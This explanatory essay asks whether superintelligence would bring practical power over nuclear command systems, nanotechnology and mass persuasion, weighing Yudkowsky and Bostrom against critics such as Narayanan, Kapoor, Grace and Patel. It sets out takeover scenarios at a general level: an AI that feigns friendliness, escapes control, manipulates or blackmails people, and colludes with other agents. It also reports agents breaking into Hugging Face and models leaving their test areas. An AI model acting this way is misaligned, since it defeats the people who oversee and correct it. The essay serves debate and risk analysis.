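# Does superhuman intelligence bring practical power? Nuclear command systems, nanotechnology weapons and mass persuasion

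## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several well-known arguments that AI could cause a global catastrophe depend on what a superintelligence could do. It might break into the systems that control nuclear weapons, design microscopic machines for use as weapons, or persuade large numbers of people to serve its ends. A superintelligence would start out as a program on somebody's computers, so anyone making these arguments has to explain how its thinking would affect the outside world. People who find the arguments convincing often point out that humans dominate stronger and faster animals almost entirely through intelligence. Critics answer that intelligence alone is not enough, because any mind also needs equipment, experiments, time and other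 people's cooperation.

The dispute reached the newspapers in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in protest at how the industry develops AI. He later wrote that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, because it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports his remark alongside the view of Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who thinks the doomsday arguments are science fiction and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". Coxon's difficulty is real, because someone can be fairly confident that a much smarter system would find a way to end humanity without having a particular way in mind.

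### Three strengths of the claim

The statement that superintelligence brings practical power can mean at least three things:

- A superintelligence would automatically have these abilities. Being that intelligent is enough, wherever the system runs and whatever connections it has.
- A superintelligence would probably acquire them, given time and ordinary access, such as an internet connection and people who talk to it.
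- A superintelligence would have them only if people supplied the means, for example control over weapons or a working laboratory.

Critics dispute the word "automatically". Most would agree that a superintelligence with its own laboratory and staff could do great harm, but they deny that intelligence alone would give it a laboratory and staff.

Writers easily shift between the three versions. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction from 2016 loosely adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), contains something close to each of them. The passage closest to the automatic version suggests that a superintelligence might discover a pattern of buzzes and hums that puts anyone who hears it into an obedient trance. The FAQ admits that this sounds silly, but replies that nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions. That reply is hard to test because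 it does not count the lack of any known mechanism as evidence against the idea.

Most of the FAQ's argument is of the second kind. In its scenario, a system with an internet connection writes a virus, spreads to every computer in the world, "including the ones that target nuclear weapons", and then bargains with humanity for the resources to build its own industry. Each step in this sequence could fail. For instance, the virus might not be able to reach the computers that target nuclear weapons.

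The FAQ also describes a superintelligence in an airtight underground chamber, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. It grants that this system is "possibly safe", but objects that it is useless unless people act on its output. To get a cancer cure from it, they would have to manufacture a chemical it designed and inject it into millions of people. The FAQ also expects that some later team will isolate its system less carefully. In the cancer example, the system gets its means of acting from people who want something in return, which is the third version.

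Taken literally, the automatic version is false if there is even one situation in which a superintelligence could not act, and the cave is such a situation. Its defenders can adopt the second version instead and concede little, since companies build AI systems in order to use them. But the second version is a claim about probabilities, so it depends on facts about locks, laboratories and audiences, and it could be true for persuasion but false for nuclear weapons.

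The third version makes the weakest claim about intelligence, but it is still worrying because it involves dangers that would remain even if superintelligence proved impossible. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), states are already integrating AI into nuclear systems without adequate frameworks for managing the consequences. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could speed up an escalating crisis and overwhelm the people in charge with information.

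### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of rival definitions, Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions.

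Legg and Hutter then turned their sentence into a formula. An agent, meaning here anything that acts, sends actions to an environment and receives perceptions back, among them a reward that marks how well it is doing. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

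The other common meaning is skill at reasoning. Legg and Hutter quote a statement signed by 52 experts, who describe intelligence as a general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter see no conflict with their own definition, although they define intelligence as the effect of such capacities and so measure results rather than mental processes.

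Defining intelligence as success at reaching goals makes capability part of its meaning, while defining it as skill at reasoning leaves open whether an intelligent agent is capable. Suppose a brilliant prisoner is alone in a locked cell, without tools, visitors or post. By the reasoning definition, she is as intelligent as she was the day before her arrest, and whether she can get out is a separate question that depends mostly on the walls and the lock. By the success definition, calling her brilliant already means that she gets what she wants in most situations, so someone who knows nothing else about her will expect her to escape soon.

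Even under the success definition, a highly intelligent agent can be powerless in a particular environment. Suppose that nothing the prisoner does in her cell can change what happens to her. Then V is the same for her as for a fool in the same cell. Her overall score, Υ, can still be very high because it adds up results over all environments, whereas a claim about breaking into nuclear command systems concerns only one. Legg and Hutter make a related point about human tests when they write that it would be a mistake to class people as unintelligent because they had little access to education.

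Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him as expecting superintelligent AI to be "something approaching absolute power". That expectation is unsurprising given his definition of intelligence, and critics object that arguments that start from such a definition are circular.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about catastrophic AI risk for two decades, also defines intelligence by its results. He and Nate Soares compare it to an engine in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have almost no parts in common, but both count as engines because of the work they do. Yudkowsky and Soares say the work of intelligence is prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about a chosen outcome). Their example of steering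 is the chess program Stockfish, which drives a game towards checkmate whatever its human opponent tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". That exception matters here because Stockfish can steer only through legal chess moves and has no influence on the power switch. They do not insist on the word "intelligence", and are happy for others to use it differently in other contexts.

The narrower meaning of intelligence is better for testing the claim, because it does not settle the question by definition. In this sense, intelligence is skill at reasoning, learning and planning, leaving aside the resources and position of whoever has it. It should include social skill. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, complains that people who hear "intelligence" think of chess and mathematics and forget social skill, which "reside[s] in the brain, not the liver". He is right,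 because working out what another person wants, fears and will believe is also reasoning. Leaving it out would decide the question of persuasion in the critics' favour before anyone had looked at the evidence.

### Superintelligence, capability, power and access

The usual definition of superintelligence is Bostrom's, which AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes. He defines it as a mind that far outdoes humans in "cognitive performance" across "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify, because it outdoes humans at only one thing. The definition covers how well a system thinks about a domain, and thinking well does not guarantee that the system gets its way there. For example, even a superintelligence cannot win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who makes no mistakes.

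Practical capability is the ability to bring about a given result in the world with the means at hand. Access is those means: the accounts, networks, money, equipment, materials and people through which a system can act. If the prisoner gets a telephone and the number of a good lawyer, her intelligence stays the same but her access increases. Her capability also increases, since she may now be able to win her release.

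Power is broader than either. It is the ability to change one's surroundings and other people's actions through any source, such as skill, wealth, authority, tools or allies. A prison governor has more power than a prisoner, though he may well be less intelligent. He can open the cell because his office leads other people to follow his orders. A clever prisoner might still gain some of that power, for example by winning over a guard. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how often intelligence can be used to gain power in this way, and what it takes to do so.

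The inference from intelligence to capability is that a system far more intelligent than humans would be able to do what humans cannot, in any practical domain. In the automatic version of the claim, this follows without further premises. The second version adds premises about time and access. In the third, capability depends mostly on people's decisions about access.

### Where the three examples come from

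Persuasion and nanotechnology entered the debate largely through Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book, which lists social manipulation and technology research among its "superpowers". In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky listed being "superhumanly persuasive" among the things people overlook when they imagine a very intelligent machine. He also proposed there that an AI could use molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines and products by placing atoms or molecules one at a time, to acquire physical infrastructure quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares now use an example from biology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another supplement to their book, they describe algae as microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. Algae show that machines of this general kind are possible, but they leave open whether a superintelligence could design and build new ones.

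The nuclear example is less developed. The *Superintelligence FAQ* mentions it in half a sentence about targeting computers, and again in a joke that warns about badly specified goals, in which an AI ordered to cure cancer hacks a nuclear base and launches the missiles because dead people do not have cancer. The FAQ does not explain how the hacking would work. Nuclear weapons get most of their attention in the wider public debate. Newsbeast's *Πώς θα μπορούσε η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη να οδηγήσει σε μια καταστροφή* (2026), a Greek article based on a New York Post report, gives the simplest form of the argument, which is that nuclear systems are strictly protected but their designers had human attackers in mind. The Los Angeles Times cites researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons. They attributed this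 to safeguards in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, procedures and links by which a state detects attack, decides and orders nuclear use. They added that the answer could change if states brought AI into the chain of decision, or if an AI gained unauthorised access.

### AI systems at the end of 2026

No publicly known system meets Bostrom's definition, though the newest models are very strong in some areas. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and one of its researchers claimed that the model surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. Two weeks before that release, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported a top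 score of 12% on a new benchmark of difficult work in fields such as chip design, biology and cybersecurity. Yet AI agents, models that take actions with software tools over many steps and with little human direction, have already entered systems they were not supposed to enter. *Why AI should worry us more than nukes* (Jagannathan, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and how Anthropic's models got out of their test areas and into the production systems of three outside organisations.

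## Why would superhuman intelligence bring superhuman practical ability?

Yudkowsky gives his bluntest answer in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism about AI that he wrote in 2022. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded.) Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) supply other parts of the case. Together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

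1. Human minds are far below the limit of what a mind can do. (About minds.)
2. The laws of physics permit technologies much more powerful than ours. (About the world.)
3. A much better mind would find plans that people cannot foresee. (About minds, although it assumes that the world contains such plans.)
4. To start on a plan, it would need only a small foothold, such as an internet connection or someone who reads its messages. (About the world.)
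5. Whichever ability it had first, it could use to get the others. (About both.)
6. Therefore no practical domain is safe from it.

The claim that human minds are far from the limit is fairly easy to accept, even for someone who doubts the premises about the world. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He adds that the theoretical limits on learning are very high. A yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so twenty perfectly chosen observations could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million. He also recalls critics who asked how anyone could know that even a superintelligence would solve protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape. He has heard that question less often since the program AlphaFold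 2 came out. His point is fair, but AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out.

The premise about unforeseeable plans rests on the idea that if a plan achieves something people cannot currently achieve, it probably uses facts they do not know, so they will not be able to follow it step by step. Yudkowsky compares it to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who would not understand why the air comes out cold. But the design would also be useless to that person, because no thirteenth-century workshop could make the compressor or supply the electricity.

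Yudkowsky uses this reasoning mainly to argue that people could not check an AI's plans for safety, and it supports that claim well. It is weaker evidence that a plan exists for any particular goal. If nobody can list a superintelligence's options, nobody can prove that a nuclear command system is safe from it, but that doesn't show that any of those options would work.

The foothold premise is the boldest. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky claims that a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" could without difficulty reach overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure. He thinks producing text for humans to look at is probably enough of a channel. His usual example is nanotechnology, developed with the help of a person who doesn't know an AI is behind the work. The word "sufficiently" makes the claim hard to test,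 since anyone could explain a failure by saying the system was not intelligent enough.

Even if all the premises are true, they don't support the conclusion that "no practical domain is safe." They make it likely that a superintelligence could do something dangerous, but not that it could do every dangerous thing people can name.

### Bostrom's superpowers

The premise that one ability leads to the others comes from chapter six of Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises the chapter. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. The first two columns below follow his list, and the third adds what each superpower would have to work through.

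| Superpower | What the AI could use it for | What it would have to work through |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Computers |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Information about other people's plans |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, steering decisions | People who listen to it |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping control | Connections to vulnerable systems |
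| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Laboratories, materials and factories |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover | Customers, and somewhere to keep the money |

Bostrom thinks that an AI with a few narrow skills could develop many others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research but bad with people might build itself social skills. In an early stage of his takeover scenario, researchers create a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself and gradually does most of that work. By the end of this stage it may have all the superpowers it originally lacked. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, escapes if it needs to, and finally acts in the open.

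An AI can turn research skill into social skill with little more than the computers it already runs on. Turning money into weapons also involves other people, who can refuse. In a discussion below the reading-group summary, one reader imagines a trading AI that wins trillions on the stock market and spends the money on research into more dangerous AI. Another replies that the world would close the stock markets rather than tolerate that much dominance by a single actor, which would make the AI's trading skill worthless.

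Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could out-research everyone else on Earth would presumably have excellent laboratories already, so it is not surprising that it could get the other superpowers. The difficult step is getting the first one, and the definition doesn't explain how a superintelligent AI would do that.

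Bostrom has another reason for thinking that modest abilities could grow into enormous ones. He asks what abilities an agent would need to take over much of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents. He concludes that the threshold is low and that human intelligence already passes it. But this thought experiment assumes plenty of time and no opposition, whereas a new superintelligence on Earth would at least have to deal with eight billion people.

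### The chess argument

Defenders of the argument often explain it with chess. An amateur playing Stockfish can be almost certain of losing but cannot say which moves will beat them, because anyone who could predict Stockfish's moves could play as well as Stockfish. So it can be reasonable to predict an outcome without knowing how it will happen. If the same is true of superintelligence, Coxon's trouble in describing specific scenarios does not count against him.

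Chess players can even put a number on the prediction. Under the standard Elo rating system, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If A is 400 points ahead, E is about 0.91, and with a lead of 800 points it is about 0.99. Nobody has to look at the board to use the formula. But the ratings themselves come from large numbers of past games, all under the same rules and from the same starting position. There is no record of contests between superintelligences and governments from which to work out a rating for either side.

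Chess players normally start with equal material, but skill can make up for some disadvantage. A strong player can start without a knight or even a queen and still beat a beginner. With only a king, though, Stockfish will lose to any decent club player who has a king and a queen, because no sequence of moves can save it. A superintelligence with no money or equipment of its own also starts at a disadvantage. We can't infer from chess whether that disadvantage is closer to missing a knight or to having only a king.

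Fixed rules also helped AlphaZero learn Go in a day. They make a simulated game exactly the same as a real one, so it could play as many practice games as it needed on a computer. Nobody has a simulation that exact of a biology laboratory or a general staff. The rules also restrict the human player to legal moves, whereas outside a game people can disconnect the machine, call for help or refuse to take part.

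Yudkowsky would say the reverse, that simple rules protect the weaker side. In the MIRI essay he grants that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a human at noughts and crosses. But in a complicated domain that people understand poorly, such as the human mind, he expects humans to lose to moves they would not understand even after seeing them. He is right that complexity gives a cleverer player more options. However, the superintelligence has to find out how the domain works before it can exploit it, and it may not be able to do that by thinking alone.

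Chess players can also see the whole board, so poker is a better comparison for situations with hidden information. The better poker player comes out ahead over many hands but can easily lose any one of them. Yudkowsky stresses that humanity has to get the first critical attempt at controlling a superintelligence right, because it may not survive to make another. An AI that people would shut down after a failed attack is in a similar position, since it could not count on having many attempts. Yudkowsky makes almost the same point when he discusses using a friendly AI to destroy the world's AI chips. He writes that it would not get a thousand failed tries "because people will notice".

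The chess argument shows that it is unfair to demand to know exactly what a superhuman AI would do before taking the danger seriously, but it gives much less reason to be confident about who would win.

### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares make their main case about capability in chapter 6 of the book, "We'd Lose". According to its online resource page, the chapter covers how an AI could threaten people from inside a computer, whether Yudkowsky and Soares are imagining impossible technology, and how long a superintelligence would need to gain a decisive technological lead.

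In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military", according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). They expect the AI to use strategies from undiscovered areas of science. They also expect it to think thousands of times faster than humans, remember far more, copy itself within minutes and avoid some human irrationality.

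The cavalry would certainly lose because modern soldiers have better weapons, developed through two centuries of science and industry, not because they are more intelligent. The comparison is good evidence that a large technological lead decides wars, but it does not show that a superintelligence could get such a lead by thinking, which critics doubt.

One objection is that an AI is stuck in a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that an AI is not really trapped if it can talk to users or reach the internet, because it can pay, blackmail, trick or simply ask people for help. It could do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do from a computer. It might take over robots, or AI companies might put it in charge of them without any prompting. It might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

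They give some real-life examples. Crime bosses have run their empires from prison. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that flattered its users, many of them demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to build a following. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

These examples show that a program can affect the physical world through people, so a chatbot isn't harmless just because it has no hands. They are weaker evidence of how much it can get people to do. A crime boss in prison is like section 1's prisoner with a telephone, except that he also has an organisation outside, which he built before his arrest and whose members still fear him or want his money. The people at the parade gave up an evening for something they expected to enjoy, which is much less to ask than helping with an attack.

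The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website gives a short answer to whether developers could simply keep the system away from the internet and from anyone it might manipulate: "They won't." This may well be right, but it is a prediction about developers rather than about intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superhuman intelligence could not break the laws of physics, but they argue that physics permits far more than humans have built. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) makes the milder claim that as people understand the world better, they gain technologies with more power to improve it and to damage it.

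In their supplement on nanotechnology, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that living things do not come close to the physical limits. Evolution has to build complex structures through steps that are each useful, while an engineer can design the finished product directly. They count only three cases in which evolution produced a freely rotating wheel, all at the scale of molecules. Aircraft carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest birds. Yudkowsky and Soares are not much troubled when a particular design fails, because a project can succeed after a thousand failed designs if one works.

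Their best historical example comes from the physicist Richard Feynman. In 1959 he calculated that, at 100 atoms for each bit, all the information in the world's books would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. This was a remarkable insight when computers filled rooms. But the figures that If Anyone Builds It gives for a modern two-terabyte memory card can also support the critics. The card's storage element is 0.6 millimetres wide, nearly five times as wide as Feynman's cube, and it holds only 1/57 as much. If it is also a cube, it stores about 1/6,000 as much in the same volume. Feynman was right about what physics allows, but getting even this far took an enormous industry more than sixty years.

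Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AI could do the same work much faster. They admit that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because it would sometimes have to wait for experiments. In the supplement *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they argue that more thinking can often replace a test or make it quicker. Much of their case depends on how often that is true. They say the book's argument would hold without nanotechnology.

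### What reviewers found missing

Kraus objects that "intelligence is not the same as power", and draws many of his examples from the book's story about a fictional AI called Sable. Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Kraus points out how much has to go right for Sable. Its developers do no real safety testing, although Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. There are no meaningful AI regulations. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects that an AI is behind the pandemic.

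Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make several of these steps harder. Kraus also suggests that cheap AI models could watch the powerful ones for signs of malice, and that by then billions of capable AI agents might exist, some of which could help stop a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans would not know how to keep those agents on their side, so the agents might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Kraus thinks controlling them may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and that even imperfect control could prevent widespread collusion.

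The story is presented as one possibility among many, so it is a little unfair to hold it to its details. Still, Kraus's list is useful because it shows where the AI's success would depend on things outside its control. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 gives some support to both sides. Unlike the investigators in the story, people worked out that AI agents were responsible, but only after the agents had got in.

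*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, accepts the claim about capability and calls it the strongest part of the book. It compares a superintelligence to a parent and humanity to a five-year-old. Children who try to trap a parent in a room usually fail because they don't know what it would take to hold one. The reviewer also doubts that people would stick to even a good containment plan, since many already run AI-written code on their own computers without checking it.

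Parents plan better than their children, but they also have the keys, the money and longer arms. A fairer comparison would be a parent locked in a cellar with a few five-year-olds as guards. The parent could probably persuade the children to open the door, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but only if one of the children could reach the key.

The reviewer in The Argument thinks the book fails to defend two premises it relies on throughout. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly without also giving it long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for further warning signs before acting makes no sense. Someone could reject both and still think that a superintelligence would be capable of killing everyone. The reviewer guesses that current projects will produce AI that is superintelligent in some respects but far from superintelligent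 in general. In that case, it would matter a great deal which abilities came first and whether they could be used to gain the others.

### The assumptions that need testing

Very little published work starts from a stated level of AI ability and asks what it would mean for a particular technology. The only public example in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system. He found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double such a system on a scale of weeks. Binder states his assumption about robots openly, so readers can change it and see what happens to the result. The general argument from intelligence has at least three assumptions that need the same treatment:

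- **Power.** A large advantage in intelligence brings a similarly large advantage in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis challenged this assumption in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes.
- **Experiment.** Thinking can replace most of the testing and building that new technology has needed so far. Yudkowsky and Soares call advanced nanotechnology "mostly" a cognitive challenge, and do not expect the testing to take very long.
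- **Access.** A small foothold can grow into the particular accounts, equipment and helpers that a plan requires, even when other people are trying to prevent it.

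## Is being more intelligent the same as being more powerful?

The assumption about power is the easiest of the three to check, because people differ in both intelligence and power, and we can see whether the two go together. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, which is almost Legg and Hutter's definition. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

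Patel could have defined intelligence more narrowly, for example as skill at handling abstract concepts, but the most powerful people in the world are not the best at that. He suspects that extreme power may correlate more with height than with abstract reasoning, and remarks that physicists are not running the world. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would be powerful therefore faces a dilemma. If "intelligence" means getting what you want, the conclusion is true by definition, but it is unclear whether AI companies are building anything very intelligent. If it means abstract reasoning, they probably are, but the conclusion no longer follows.

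Legg and Hutter's formula does not give Stalin the highest score, because it counts results in every environment and he owed his success to one position in one country. On a desert island or in a physics laboratory, he might have done no better than anyone else. The definition therefore withstands the Stalin example, but it gives little support to the argument about catastrophe, since even a top scorer can be as powerless as the prisoner in section 1.

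The narrow definition also leaves out social skill. One reader of Patel's essay objects that an AI trained on the right data could combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people. Patel had already granted most of this, writing that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he objects that AI companies make their models smarter by training them for valuable tasks such as coding, and that being good at those tasks has little to do with power. That fairly describes much current training, but companies could train for other things.

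However, even an AI with excellent political skills would not have a politician's authority. Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get lots of people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. When an American president leaves office, he is as shrewd as before but can no longer order a missile launch. His shrewdness may well have helped him win the office, so skill can lead to authority. But winning it took years of competing against rivals in public, and it depended on voters who were willing to choose him.

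### Power through tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want people to ask how much power AI has instead of how intelligent it is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to knowledge, tools and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, in a sense, people who can alter the planet's climate are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

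Intelligence was important in the history of technology, since people needed it to invent the tools. But it increased human power through things that many generations had to invent, build and pass on. An AI could use those same things if it could get hold of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. First, AI systems become more capable, meaning better at tasks, and gain power as a result. Then that power leads to people losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing, but they want to prevent it from turning into power, for example by giving each system only the access it needs for its job. They say that people who worry about superintelligence have given up on this and concentrate instead on giving very capable systems good aims.

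They also expect that AI systems will have to earn their power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI could not get a factory just by rewriting its code to think twice as fast.

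This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically brings power, but it depends on people being careful. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues reply that the most aggressive users will set the pace, whatever cautious institutions do. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and say that this mostly bypassed the doctors' institutions. A system that behaves well only until it has enough power would also pass the paperclip test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this possibility but call it an engineering problem to deal with during development and use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also got their access without earning it.

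Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is reasonable in an essay about the economy and society, but it means their argument offers little reassurance about nuclear weapons.

They also make the bolder claim that people who use AI as a tool are at least as intelligent as the AI itself, in any sense of the word that matters. They admit that chess is an exception, since a human paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. But they think few real tasks are like chess, and they expect trained people to keep up with AI at tasks such as persuading others to act against their own interests. This comparison assumes that the AI is helping. People can't count an AI's abilities as their own if it is working against them, and they would need other AI systems that they could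 trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, partly because nobody can measure intelligence across species on a single scale. Alexander and colleagues answer with a joke paper from 2017 that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person depends on whether you compare length or weight, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person on any sensible measure. Similarly, it may be impossible to say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. Alexander and colleagues are right that a vague scale is no reason to dismiss superintelligence. But knowing that a machine is more intelligent than a person doesn't tell us what it could do without the resources and conditions it depends on.

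### IQ, income and office

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. One is that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and Grace knows of no reason to think that a difference in intelligence will eventually outweigh differences in all of these.

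Her evidence is rough but suggestive. People with an IQ of 130, which only about one person in fifty reaches, earn something like $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, or $200 to $620 for each extra point. That is a useful advantage, but far too small to let anyone take over a country. Elected politicians are somewhat more intelligent than the people they represent, though the two groups overlap heavily. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not have major influence in the world.

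One reader of Patel's essay asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. They probably couldn't, so intelligence does matter up to a point. Powerful people also benefit from other people's intelligence because they can hire physicists, but the physicists then work for them.

A common reply to this kind of evidence is that humans are all very similar in intelligence. Height makes little difference to which professional basketball players are best because nearly all of them are tall, but height still matters in basketball. If human intelligence also covers only a narrow range, comparing people may hide the effect of a very large difference.

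Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart. By the formula in section 2, the weaker player could expect to score about one point in 100,000 games against the stronger. Grace estimates that the gap between an amateur and a program that moves at random is between 400 and 2,800 points, so the human range isn't obviously small compared with the range below it. Computers also took decades to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and beating the world champion in 1997.

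This shows that human performance varies enormously, but a lot of the variation in chess comes from practice, so it is weaker evidence about general intelligence. IQ figures are a good reason to doubt that an AI slightly cleverer than the cleverest humans would quickly become powerful, but they provide little evidence about an AI as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. He thinks this is because intelligence benefits other people, with smarter societies saving more, cooperating more and organising themselves to build things like space shuttles. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it acquire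 an empire.

The national correlation is difficult to interpret. Rich countries can afford better schools and healthcare, which raise test scores, so wealth must explain part of the correlation. Averaging also tends to cancel out individual luck, which can make a correlation between countries stronger than one between people even if nobody benefits from anyone else's intelligence. To show that people do benefit, one would have to find that an extra IQ point goes with a larger difference in income between countries than between people in the same country. Still, if Patel is right about the cause, his evidence is less comforting than his dilemma, because it suggests that a large group of intelligent AI systems might gain a great deal of power even if each would gain little alone.

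### Chimpanzees and culture

The argument that humans dominate other animals through intelligence seems to fit chimpanzees especially well. They are our closest living relatives, and their survival now depends largely on what humans decide.

Grace thinks that explanation is wrong. She believes humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries over time. A genius in the Stone Age may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's power does come from intelligence, but very little of it is their own. They also have banks, the internet and millions of strangers to trade with. Grace cites Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* as the standard work on this view, though she admits she had not read it.

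Accumulated culture explains the difference between Alice and Bob well, since their brains are alike, but it explains less of the difference between Bob and a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee raised in a human home is surrounded by the same culture as a child, but it never learns to read or run a business. Some difference between their minds must allow the child to use what other people have worked out. That difference may be a talent for learning from others rather than for solving problems alone, but both count as intelligence here. So individual intelligence is necessary for human power, but far from sufficient.

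Grace's account counts against the claim that a single superhuman AI would race ahead. Most of what anyone can do depends on the technology their society already has. Someone twice as clever as everybody else can perhaps buy a larger share of that technology, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took around a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. We shouldn't expect an AI that is somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a hundred thousand people.

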